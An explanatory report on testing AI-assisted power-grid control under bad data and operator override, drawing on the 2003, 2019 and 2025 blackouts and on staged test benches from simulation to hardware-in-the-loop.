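# Integrated safety testing of AI-assisted power control under degraded data and operator override

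## AI in power system control and the people who supervise it

Electric grids hold almost no energy in their wires, so generators and batteries have to supply power at nearly the same rate as customers use it. If supply falls short, the frequency of the alternating current (nominally 50 or 60 cycles a second) drops, and a large enough drop makes equipment disconnect automatically. An overloaded line heats up, sags and may trip, which pushes its power onto neighbouring lines. Layers of automatic control keep frequency and line loading within limits, and operators in control rooms monitor these controls and step in when necessary.

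Kroposki recounts in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that engineers have used AI in energy systems since the 1980s, beginning with rule-based expert systems. The newer tools are programs that learn from operating data, and language models that can read alarms and procedures and propose a response. In supervised AI-assisted control, an AI recommends or issues commands while a human operator watches and can intervene. An integrated test runs the AI, the conventional controls, the communications, the equipment and the operator together in one trial. The trials most relevant to safety are those in which some measurements are missing or wrong and the operator takes over partway through.

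### From a sensor to a command

Measuring the power flow on a transmission line starts at the substation, where instrument transformers scale the line's current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle. A remote terminal unit, a small industrial computer, converts the scaled signals to numbers and calculates the flow in megawatts. Every few seconds, the control centre polls the unit through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects measurements and carries remote commands. The control centre then stores the reading, usually with a time stamp and a quality flag.

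Thousands of such readings never agree perfectly. Meters have errors, and replies from different substations describe slightly different moments. A state estimator, software that combines redundant measurements and a network model into a best estimate of grid conditions, reconciles them. In the standard version it searches for the state x, meaning the voltage magnitude and phase angle at every node, that minimises

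J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is one measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the network model predicts for it, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight. Suppose the meters at the two ends of a short line with negligible losses read 100 MW and 104 MW, with typical errors of 1 MW and 2 MW. The best fit is 100.8 MW, much closer to the more accurate meter's reading.

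The estimate then feeds programs that simulate what could happen next. At the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's transmission grid, one of these is real-time contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of a line or generator and flags the overloads that would follow. It runs every five minutes, according to Phipps in *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability*. An AI program usually belongs at about this point. It may read the estimate, the raw SCADA values, weather forecasts or maintenance records, and its output may be a sentence on a screen or a set-point, the target value a controller sends to equipment.

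When a set-point goes out, SCADA carries it to the plant, where a local controller, either a generator's governor or the electronics of a battery's inverter, adjusts the output. The next scan brings back the changed flow, which closes the control loop. If the flow reading has frozen, though, the AI's last command seems to have had no effect, and an AI that responds by sending a larger one will overshoot.

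Protective relays bypass nearly all of this path. They take their signals from instrument transformers in the same substation and open a circuit breaker there, with no SCADA, estimator, AI or operator in between.

### How much time a person has

The speed of each layer determines what a person can usefully do there. The figures below are typical but vary between grids.

| Layer | Typical time | Room for a person |
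| --- | --- | --- |
| Protective relays and breakers | Milliseconds to tenths of a second | None; engineers choose the settings beforehand |
| Inverter and governor response | Milliseconds to tens of seconds | None in the moment |
| Central adjustment of generator set-points | Every few seconds | Watching, and suspending the automation |
| Contingency analysis and market dispatch | About five minutes | Reviewing results, replacing individual instructions |
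| Emergency action by operators | Roughly 15 to 30 minutes | People study, telephone and decide |
| Starting large plants, planning maintenance | Hours to months | People decide, with software studies |

For the emergency row, CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026) gives actual time limits. RC West is CAISO's reliability coordination service, which oversees grids across much of the western United States. When its real-time tools indicate an "insecure operating state", in which one more failure could bring down the grid across a wide area, coordinators have 15 minutes to show that the indication is false. If they cannot, they must contact the transmission operator concerned and begin preliminary steps, such as pausing scheduled outages. For high-voltage equipment, failing to disprove the problem within 30 minutes is itself grounds for declaring the state. Once they declare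 it, coordinators have 30 minutes to end it.

Coordinators used these powers several times in the summer of 2026, according to CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026). On 16 June a wildfire left lines overloaded in the area of the utility NV Energy, and RC West issued an instruction to shed load (disconnect customers) because it feared a cascade. Two later interventions were partly responses to problems with the contingency analysis software. On 2 July RC West capped the output of the SunZia line at 1,064 MW because of concerns about how the analysis modelled an automatic protection scheme. On 27 July the analysis did not converge for some possible failures between two south-western utilities. The calculation found no solution, which can mean that the grid is in danger or that the model is faulty, but RC West still declared an insecure operating state and ordered mitigation.

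Half an hour can be too little time for an operator to fix a problem on the grid. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how operators worked at RTE, the French transmission operator. When they saw a problem coming, they mostly explored remedies by hand and checked each one in a simulation tool. They could reroute power by switching lines, change what generators produced, use storage, or cut consumption by a few percent. Switching is quick, but starting a generator can take hours, so some remedies are available only if the operator acts before the problem occurs. Marot and colleagues proposed an AI assistant because operators could no longer keep up with everything on dozens of screens. Operators faced more information, more uncertainty and more interdependent decisions, with few indications of what to do.

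### Advising, acting after approval, acting under supervision

An AI that advises gives the operator information or a recommendation, and the operator carries out any action through the usual controls. An AI that acts after approval prepares a specific command and sends it once the operator accepts. An AI that acts under supervision sends commands on its own while the operator watches and can override it by blocking, replacing or ending its control.

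In practice, these roles differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is busy with a telephone call, advice goes unused and a command awaiting approval is not carried out, but a supervised AI keeps acting. Its authority is the set of actions it may take without human approval, which designers can widen or narrow in steps. Testers of an advisory tool therefore have to find out whether operators follow bad advice, while testers of a supervised controller also have to find out whether operators notice a bad command in time to stop it.

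How quickly decisions must be made also limits which role an AI can have. An operator needs several seconds to read and judge a proposal, so requiring approval suits decisions in the five-minute layer and slower. If operators had to approve generator adjustments every few seconds, they would either fall behind or start clicking "yes" by reflex. An AI should therefore be used at that pace only if it can act under supervision, without waiting for approval.

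Researchers classify the roles of AI and operators in slightly different ways. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps with software tools. They distinguished AI that supports operators, AI that adds to existing automation, and AI that takes over parts of the operation. Inadequate human oversight was one of the gaps they found in every field they examined, including power systems. Marot and colleagues borrowed a scale from urban railways that runs from manual operation without automatic protection (grade 0) through semi-automatic operation (grade 2) to unattended operation (grade 4). They placed their assistant closest to grade 2, although their design centres on the operator rather than the automation.

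Marot and colleagues opposed a fully autonomous grid because they thought only people could reasonably provide coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation. AI systems have become far more capable since 2020, and the argument about explanation has probably weakened. Responsibility is harder to hand over to an AI. Operators in North America hold certificates from NERC, which writes the continent's reliability standards, and Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, lists whether an AI could meet that certification among the hurdles to control-room use. Marot and colleagues also recognized a weakness in their own position. Persuasive recommendations can lead operators to rely on the system and lose their skill, so the person who remains responsible is less able to take over when it fails.

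### What control rooms run in 2026

Most of the AI in daily use in power system control makes forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes two tools deployed at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible customers. Both update hourly and look ahead two hours in five-minute steps, with coarser forecasts for the next day and week. Staff see the results in a web tool. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that in October 2026 utilities across the industry were using AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable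 to trace afterward what information an AI system had used, what action it took and why. That would seriously hinder investigations of a failed test or a blackout.

ERCOT was also developing a tool to detect anomalies in market prices. Its staff had traced most of these anomalies to erroneous input data in the program that dispatches generators, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. That program uses conventional optimisation rather than machine learning, so software was already dispatching power plants on faulty data before AI was involved. In August 2025, ERCOT listed language-model support for operators only as a possibility.

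CAISO's Genie is the best-documented language-model tool in this area, though its status takes some work to establish. Open Access Technology International (OATI), a software vendor, built it to check requests to take lines and generators out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a prototype that looks for anomalies in new requests, identifies the affected parts of the grid and recommends next steps, citing the procedures and past requests behind each answer. Its suggestions remain "advisory", and operators make the final decision.

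Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that in July 2025 CAISO's operators were testing Genie's four agents one at a time. Each agent is a program for one subtask, such as finding keywords or similar past outages. OATI had written synthetic test cases, and parallel testing was to come later. The first measure of success was the time operators spent on reviews. In *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025), CAISO's chief executive still called the project a pilot at the end of the year. In May 2026 RC West said it was "testing a new AI tool" that monitors the next day's generating capacity across its area, but it did not name the product.

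OATI reports a more advanced deployment. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro recounts a talk by CAISO's Gopinathan at a 2026 engineering conference and describes Genie as live in production. According to the article, Genie analyses more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night, and a view of capacity margins is also live. The account may well be accurate, since it came a year after the early tests and the capacity view resembles the tool RC West was testing in May. But Khuhro is a senior vice president of OATI, which sells Genie, and the article gives speeds and no error rates. Even if every claim is true, Genie processes paperwork and provides briefings but does not send set-points.

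The research tools might do more, but they have less operating experience behind them. Engineers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, are developing eGridGPT, which joins a language model to a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid on which the software can try an action before recommending it. Kroposki gives the intended workloads as 1,000 simulated scenarios in half an hour and floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. A related alarm tool, SEA-IT, comes closest to acting after approval. In Kroposki's illustration, it reports that measurements have stopped arriving from several substations and shows a yes-or-no prompt to restart the communication link. It then shows prompts to rerun the power-flow calculation and, as frequency falls, to redispatch generation. The prompts for restarting the link and redispatching generation look alike on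 the screen, although a mistake in redispatch would do far more damage.

By June 2026 SEA-IT had a working dashboard with an AI model on local hardware. Running it locally matters because, according to Kroposki, NERC's security rules keep cloud services out of this setting. Choi's other hurdles concern the AI itself: grids obey physical laws while models give probabilistic answers, extreme events may lie outside the training data, and confidentiality agreements keep most of the useful data from developers. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding further AI tools to support operators in real time.

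In Europe, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) examined GridOptions, a decision-support tool for congested transmission lines. GridOptions offered a single mode of interaction, in which the AI assisted and the human kept full control. In April 2025, the paper described AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy". Forecasting and document review have advanced since then. But none of the tools described here sends set-points to equipment on its own, so their daily use provides little evidence of how supervised control behaves when its data fail.

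### An example microgrid

The small, invented microgrid below illustrates the problem. It has no connection to the main grid, and its figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Part | Size | At the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers' load | 2.0 MW | Drawing 2.0 MW |
| Solar panels | 0.8 MW | Producing 0.8 MW |
| Battery | 1.5 MW, 3 MWh | Supplying 1.2 MW |
| Diesel generator | 2.5 MW, 30 seconds to start | Off |

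The battery does the balancing. Its inverter holds the frequency steady and, within its limits, supplies whatever is left over:

battery power = load − solar − diesel

At the start that is 2.0 − 0.8 − 0 = 1.2 MW. This value follows from the other three, without anyone commanding it, and changes within a fraction of a second when they do.

The AI schedules the diesel generator. Every 5 seconds it reads the load, the solar output, the battery's power and remaining energy, and the generator's state, then sends the generator a set-point, which may be zero. A baseline controller with simpler, conventional logic is on standby and can run the equipment without the AI. An operator watches all of this on a screen and can override the AI.

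A battery that is supplying 1.2 MW and can deliver 1.5 MW has 0.3 MW to spare, so solar output can fall from 0.8 to 0.5 MW before the battery reaches its limit. If a cloud cuts solar output to zero at a steady rate over one minute, the battery reaches that limit after 22.5 seconds. A diesel generator started at the first dip is ready after 30 seconds. By then the battery is 0.1 MW short, and either the microgrid disconnects some customers or the frequency begins to fall. The diesel could run all day, since at 2.5 MW it can carry the full load alone, but it would burn fuel even if no cloud came. The AI's purpose is to forecast well enough that the diesel can safely stay off.

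Errors in the other direction do harm more slowly. With the diesel at full output and the sun out, 2.5 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 1.3 MW flows into the battery. The battery can charge at that rate, but an empty one fills in about 2.3 hours, and after that nothing can absorb the surplus. If the AI has the wrong figure for the stored energy, it may not predict when the battery will be full.

A controller that sends a command every 5 seconds sends 720 an hour, too many for an operator to approve one by one, so the AI acts under supervision instead. The operator can still start the diesel by hand. For the one-minute cloud, the operator must press the button at least 7.5 seconds before the solar output starts to fall.

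## Why certified parts can fail as a system

Component certification is evidence that one device or program meets its own specification, usually from tests done in isolation from the rest of the system. A laboratory might certify the diesel generator in the example microgrid by starting it from cold many times, confirming that it is ready within 30 seconds, and loading it to 2.5 MW. It would certify the battery's inverter by connecting it to a programmable power supply in place of the grid, varying the voltage and frequency, and checking that the inverter stays connected and still delivers 1.5 MW. A buyer can learn from the certificates what each part will do under the stated conditions. The results also apply to other units of the same design with the same settings.

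The conditions stated on each certificate leave out the other parts. When the one-minute cloud arrives, the microgrid would run short of power even though both certificates were accurate, because the battery reaches its limit 7.5 seconds before the diesel is ready. A laboratory testing either part alone would not find this gap.

A backup looks more reliable than it is when it shares inputs with the system it backs up. Suppose the AI and the baseline controller each send a bad command in one hour out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. But suppose both read the same solar meter, the meter is wrong for one hour in 10,000, and a wrong reading always makes both send bad commands. Joint failures are then about a hundred times more common, and separate tests with good solar data would not reveal this.

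Parts can also be in conflicting modes. If the operator starts the diesel generator by hand while the AI is still in automatic, the AI's next set-point may be zero, which shuts the generator down again within 5 seconds. The start button and the AI's command link both work as specified, but neither specification defines which command takes priority. Similarly, a certificate for an override button covers whether the button works, but not whether the screen gives the operator a reason to press it.

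Official investigations of three large power failures give this argument mixed support, because several of the parts that failed had not met their requirements in the first place. The investigations describe conventional automation and the people running it, not AI.

### The alarms and the state estimator, August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), some parts of the United States waited four days for power. Software had failed that afternoon in the control rooms of FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout began, and the Midwest ISO (MISO), FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator. MISO had the job that RC West now does in the western states.

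At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a solution that disagreed with the measurements by more than the acceptable error. A 230 kV line was out of service, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link to pass its status to the estimator. The predicted flows hᵢ(x) in the formula for J(x) therefore assumed the line was in service, and no state x could fit the measured flows well. An analyst corrected the line's status by hand and had a good solution by 13:00. To look for the fault, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch, so the estimator was no longer running automatically, although it would have passed any test of the estimator itself at that moment.

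Staff discovered the mistake at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had gone out of service after hitting a tree at 14:02. It was in the territory of another coordinator, PJM, and MISO had no automatic link for its status either. A MISO operator mistakenly said the line was in service, so an engineer kept trying to solve a network model that included it until the operator telephoned PJM at 15:29. The tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began. The Task Force's modelling showed that losing Stuart–Atlanta had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area, so the loss contributed to the blackout only by stopping the estimator.

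At FirstEnergy, the alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing a single event, and new data piled up until its buffers overflowed. FirstEnergy had no system to warn operators that the alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that conditions were normal. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. As designed, the standby server took over everything that had been running on it, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took as long as 59 seconds. The strip-chart pens in the control room kept drawing the last valid value as a flat line, and there is no sign that any operator noticed.

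The servers had automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who did not tell the control room. The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics confirmed that all the expected processes were running. The alarm program was running but still frozen. The diagnostics were in effect a component test, and only an alarm arriving on an operator's screen would have shown that the alarms were working again. The IT staff first heard that the alarms were down at 15:42, from an operator. Earlier, at 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP had called about a FirstEnergy line that had tripped and reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed the information because no alarm matched it, although valid measurements were still reaching the control system.

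Three of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41 while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. All three had touched trees that should have been trimmed, a maintenance failure that no test of control-room software would have found. The alarm program that stalled was a defective part. It had failed before, though FirstEnergy said it had never failed in this way.

An integrated test could have exposed what happened after the stall. Testers could freeze the alarm program, let the servers switch over, and time how long operators take to notice, which took more than an hour during the actual failure. They could also give the estimator a wrong line status and see whether staff in two control rooms correct it. Because staff forgot the trigger, testers should also check automation when it is returned to service. It is less clear whether working alarms would have been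 enough. Operators had about an hour to act after the first line failed, but FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis, so its operators might have known about the line and still missed the danger.

### Hornsea and the small generators, August 2019

The British power cut of 9 August 2019 was much smaller and shorter. Lightning struck a 400 kV line at 16:52:33, and the line's protection cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, as it should. The energy regulator's investigation, *9 August 2019 power outage report* (Ofgem, 2020), gives the generation losses that followed.

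| Time after the lightning | What stopped supplying power | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within about 1 second | Small generators with protection that reacts to a sudden shift in the voltage wave | About 150 MW |
| Within about 1 second | Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm | 737 MW |
| Within about 1 second | Steam turbine at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station | 244 MW |
| Moments later | Small generators with protection that reacts to rapidly falling frequency | 350–430 MW |
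| About 1 minute | One of Little Barford's gas turbines | 210 MW |
| About 1 minute | More small generators, as frequency reached 49 Hz | About 200 MW |

The system operator, National Grid ESO, held reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW. By the fourth row of the table, the loss had reached about 1,500 MW. When the frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, automatic equipment disconnected 892 MW of demand, which cut off 1.15 million customers. Power was back within 45 minutes.

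Hornsea's failure involved reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current circuit that flows back and forth without doing any net work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. According to Ørsted, the farm's operator, quoted in Watt-Logic (2019), the farm first injected reactive power and restored the voltage, as intended. Over the next few hundred milliseconds, a poorly damped resonance developed at a frequency below the grid's own, and automatic protection disconnected most of the turbines. Ofgem found that the onshore control system had worked as expected, but the offshore turbine controllers reacted incorrectly to voltage fluctuations on the farm's own network, and an instability grew between the onshore and offshore controls. The same instability had appeared about ten minutes earlier without shutting anything down.

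Two controllers can pass separate tests and still amplify a voltage swing when they are connected. As a hypothetical example, suppose each responds to a voltage swing with an opposite swing 1.1 times as large. On the test bench, a laboratory power supply holds its voltage whatever the controller does, so the swing doesn't build up. If the two controllers respond to each other, every round trip multiplies the swing by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and after ten round trips it is 6.7 times its original size. If each factor were 0.9, the swing would instead shrink to about an eighth of its original size. Whether the swing grows or shrinks depends on the product of the two factors, which neither bench test measures.

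The earlier compliance checks had not covered much of this. Hornsea was still being built and had met only the requirements for exporting power on an interim basis. Ofgem found that ESO had relied significantly on the farm's self-certification, even though the connection was complex, and had a limited understanding of how the onshore and offshore controls interacted. Ørsted and its equipment manufacturer had modelled the farm at its full planned 1,200 MW and found problems with voltage control, which they did not discuss with ESO. None of the simulations had predicted trouble at the 799 MW the farm was producing, or a shutdown at any output. Ørsted had planned a software update for 13 August and installed it on the 10th, the day after the power cut.

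Hornsea is a poor example of a certified part because it had not finished certification and it broke the rule that a generator must stay connected through a fault and recover at least 90% of its output within half a second. But the cause was an interaction within the farm. Hornsea was one part of the grid operator's system, but it was also Ørsted's own system of turbines, cables and onshore equipment, so certifying the whole farm would have required testing that equipment together. Connecting the real controllers to a simulated offshore network and briefly lowering the voltage might well have revealed the instability.

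The small generators fit the argument better. Their protection is meant to stop them from running when they are cut off from the main grid. Older rules allowed some of them to disconnect when frequency changed by 0.125 Hz per second, and many did. Each unit behaved as the rules permitted, but together they removed hundreds of megawatts when the grid was running short. The generators that disconnected at 49 Hz may not have complied with a 2010 rule change, and Ofgem suspected that manufacturers had built in some settings that neither the owners nor the network companies knew about. ESO had known about the general risk for years, though, so accurate data and larger reserves would have helped more than discovering the problem again.

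The emergency disconnection also partly offset its own effect. It removed 892 MW of demand from local networks but relieved the transmission system of only 350 MW. About 550 MW of small generation had apparently been lost at the same moment, for reasons Ofgem could not fully explain.

The railway power supply standard required trains to run normally only between 49 and 51 Hz. When the frequency fell below 49 Hz, 29 trains shut down, apparently in line with their makers' interpretation of the standard. Drivers restarted some of them, but 22 stayed locked out until a technician arrived, and these caused most of the disruption on the lines into two London terminals. A test that lowered the supply frequency for a few seconds and then had a driver try to restart the train would have revealed the problem.

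At Little Barford, three independent speed sensors on the steam turbine gave different readings, and the control system shut the turbine down. The owner had confirmed after a refurbishment in 2011–12 that the station still complied, but ESO had not tested this independently. Nobody established why the readings differed, so it is impossible to say which test would have caught the fault.

### Voltage, plants and protection, April 2025

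At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Digital Substation puts the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, the entire demand of both countries at the time. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, found no single root cause (*Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026). It was the first European blackout in which excessive voltage drove the cascade.

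Most of Spain's wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor. They absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to their output:

Q = P × tan φ

Here P is the plant's output, Q is the reactive power it absorbs, and φ is an angle that the fixed power factor sets. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) less, and the voltage rises even if it was already too high. Spanish rules at the time required these plants to operate at a fixed power factor.

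Two episodes of oscillation had disturbed the grid in the half hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised voltages. Power Magazine reports that from 12:32:00 large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and voltages rose at many points. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW. Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, followed by another 928 MW in the next two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the transformer tripped, the peninsula's grid was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe.

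In the Granada trip, the transformer's overvoltage protection acted on its 220 kV side, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The voltage on the 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV ceiling used elsewhere in Europe. An operator watching the transmission voltage would have seen a normal reading while the plants behind the transformer were about to disconnect.

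Several of the contributing parts worked as designed. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The grid and the plants could therefore both meet their limits with a margin of only 5 kV, or none. The shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, needed manual switching. Operators had disconnected some when the oscillations lowered the voltage, and ENTSO-E reports that only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. The automatic load-shedding schemes also operated correctly, but engineers had designed them for falling frequency. Disconnecting customers does not lower an excessive voltage and can raise it. The rules for classifying incidents also assumed slower events. According to a passage of the final report reposted on the legal blog gruizlegal (2026), voltage exceeded 1.1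 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, but a formal voltage violation must last more than 30 seconds.

Other parts did not comply with the rules. The experts found overvoltage protection set below the required limits at some plants, and some of it acted with no delay to let a brief spike pass. A technician could have found the wrong settings by reading them at the plant. Several large conventional generators supplied or absorbed the expected reactive power less than 75% of the time, although ENTSO-E says some may have had exemptions.

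Planning depended on these parts behaving correctly. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said its daily calculations for the whole system always assumed that every generator met its obligations. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable on the evening of 27 April, and that after security assessments the next morning Red Eléctrica decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

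Non-compliant plants' share of the blame is still in dispute. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the head of the power companies' association faults Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (power from large rotating machines). ENTSO-E's experts declined to assign liability. González's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026) reports that the regulator, the CNMC, has criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination and warned that nobody has ever fully tested the process for restoring power. The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). In early December 2026 it was preparing the first penalties, for minor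 infringements. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) lists three cases in the most serious category, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia.

An integrated test of this failure would have had to rely mostly on simulation, since testers could not risk a blackout on the real grid. In the experts' own simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while more rotating mass would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe. But the experts already knew what to look for, and they still had significant difficulty obtaining good data from Spanish generators and distribution companies. A simulation run in March 2025 with the settings that plants were supposed to have could easily have produced a reassuring result. To be useful, it would have needed the settings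 actually installed and realistic times for operators to switch the reactors.

*Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2026) lists the blackout, alongside failures of AI-enabled surgery and AI-assisted drilling, as a case of models that do well on benchmarks and then fail in use. The evidence does not support that example, because ENTSO-E's account of the causes concerns voltage control, protection settings and manual switching. The paper's broader claim, that reliability depends on interactions as well as on the model, fits the evidence from all three blackouts.

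### Why engineers still test parts separately

An engineer could cite these investigations in favour of component tests. Someone could have found the overgrown trees, wrong relay settings and stalling alarm program by examining each separately, without a replica of the grid.

Testing parts separately takes far less time than testing them together, which is a large part of the case for it. Suppose the example microgrid has five parts to test (solar inverter, battery, diesel, AI and baseline controller) and each has four operating modes. Testing every mode of every part separately takes 5 × 4 = 20 trials, while testing every combination takes 4⁵ = 1,024. At half an hour per trial, the separate tests take 10 hours and the combined tests take 512 hours, or about three weeks of continuous running. These totals don't include trials with bad measurements or operator intervention. Bench tests can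 also push a part to destruction, which few owners would allow in a connected plant.

Component tests also help locate faults. When an integrated test fails, the cause may lie in any part or in any connection between parts. MISO's engineer spent most of an hour on an estimator that was working properly but could not solve because a line status from outside MISO's territory was wrong. Little Barford's three sensors disagreed during a grid-wide disturbance, and investigators never learned why. If each part has already passed its own test, a fault in the assembled system is much more likely to be in the connections. Bench measurements, such as a diesel's actual starting time, also make the model of the whole system more accurate.

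This is a good argument for testing parts first, but integrated tests are still needed. Better tree trimming would have prevented FirstEnergy's line failures, but the alarms would still have been silent the next time a line failed for another reason. According to Power Magazine, ENTSO-E's experts recommended work at both levels. They said grid operators should verify protection settings at each plant, and grid companies and power producers should hold regular joint drills. Standards for testing whole plants also exist, although certifying individual equipment is far more common.

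An integrated test can include every part of a system and still miss a failure if some of those parts are inaccurate models. Before the power cut, for example, Ørsted and its supplier had modelled the Hornsea wind farm's voltage control, but their simulations did not reproduce what the real controllers did at 799 MW.

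## Test benches, from simulation to the live site

Engineers can narrow the gap between a model and a real plant by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages. Each stage tends to cost more than the last, so finding faults early usually saves money. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advise testing in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book on controllers that learn by trial and error, gives a typical sequence: offline evaluation, simulator stress tests, replay on a digital twin, shadow mode, limited live use and full deployment. This sequence has no stage for power equipment or operators, so the table adds both.

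| Stage | Real | Simulated | Faults that testers can inject safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline simulation | The AI's decision rule | Everything else | Any, including blackouts |
| Real control software on a simulated grid | The AI and baseline controller programs | Grid, equipment and usually the operator | Any, plus crashes and late messages |
| Controller hardware-in-the-loop | Controllers and communication links as well | Grid and power equipment | Any grid fault, cut cables, dead controllers |
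| Power hardware-in-the-loop | Some inverters or generators as well | The rest of the grid | Faults within the real equipment's ratings |
| Operator simulator | Operators, screens and procedures | Grid and equipment | Any, including false readings and silent alarms |
| Shadow mode | The whole site and its live data | Nothing, but the AI's commands go only to a log | Errors in the AI's copy of the data |
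| Limited live operation | Everything | Nothing | Small faults that the baseline controller can contain |

### Simulated grids

*PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for training and comparing AI controllers, includes a microgrid much like the example one. Solar panels, a battery, a diesel generator and a main-grid connection supply a data centre. When a simulated outage cuts the connection, any demand the microgrid cannot meet counts as violating a hard limit.

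Testers can also corrupt the data at this stage. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a trial of an AI that relieved overloaded lines on a simulated 14-node grid while a second program disturbed its observations. With the disturbance parameter at 20%, the grid survived about 95% as long as it did with clean observations. The trial had no communication links, equipment or operator, so the result covers only the AI's decisions.

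An offline simulation usually waits for the AI to answer before it moves on. If the AI takes 7 seconds over a decision that is due every 5, the simulated grid pauses and the test may still pass. Running the real control software against a simulator that runs in real time exposes such delays, along with bad time-outs and failed restarts. BC-Simplex, a scheme that falls back from an AI to a simpler controller, has been tested on a real-time simulator. Such tests can still miss faults in the site's own computers and wiring.

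### Real controllers and real power

In controller hardware-in-the-loop, engineers connect the actual controller to the simulator through its normal communication ports. The simulator recalculates the state of the grid many times a second, sends measurements to the controller and applies the commands it gets back. In *Lessons Learned From Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing of Microgrid Control Systems*, Limpaecher, Salcedo and colleagues (2017) recommend the method partly because it covers scenarios that are too risky, or even impossible, to test in the field. The inverters and engines are still models, though, so errors in those models can make the test results wrong.

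Power hardware-in-the-loop adds real equipment. The simulator calculates the voltage at an inverter's terminals, and an amplifier reproduces that voltage. The inverter responds with a real current, which sensors measure and feed back into the simulation. Delays or errors in this loop can make the bench unstable even when the plant would be stable.

*Site-Specific Evaluation of Microgrid Controller Using Controller and Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop* (Prabakar, Pratt and colleagues, 2019) describes a test bench for the Borrego Springs microgrid in California. The bench connected a real microgrid controller, two real diesel controllers, a solar inverter and a battery inverter to simulated diesel engines, feeders and customers. The 0.5 MW solar inverter was the same model as those on site, with the same firmware, but it had to represent a 26 MW plant. Multiplying its current by 52 also multiplied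 its harmonics (unwanted currents at multiples of the grid frequency), and the loop between the hardware and the simulation became unstable at about a third of the inverter's rated power.

Prabakar and colleagues fixed the bench by calculating the inverter's power and using that, instead of the raw current, to drive the simulation. The fix suits tests of power scheduling, but it probably hid any effect that the harmonics of a real 26 MW plant would have on the grid. They also warned that disconnecting from the main grid might cause larger transients in the field than on the bench.

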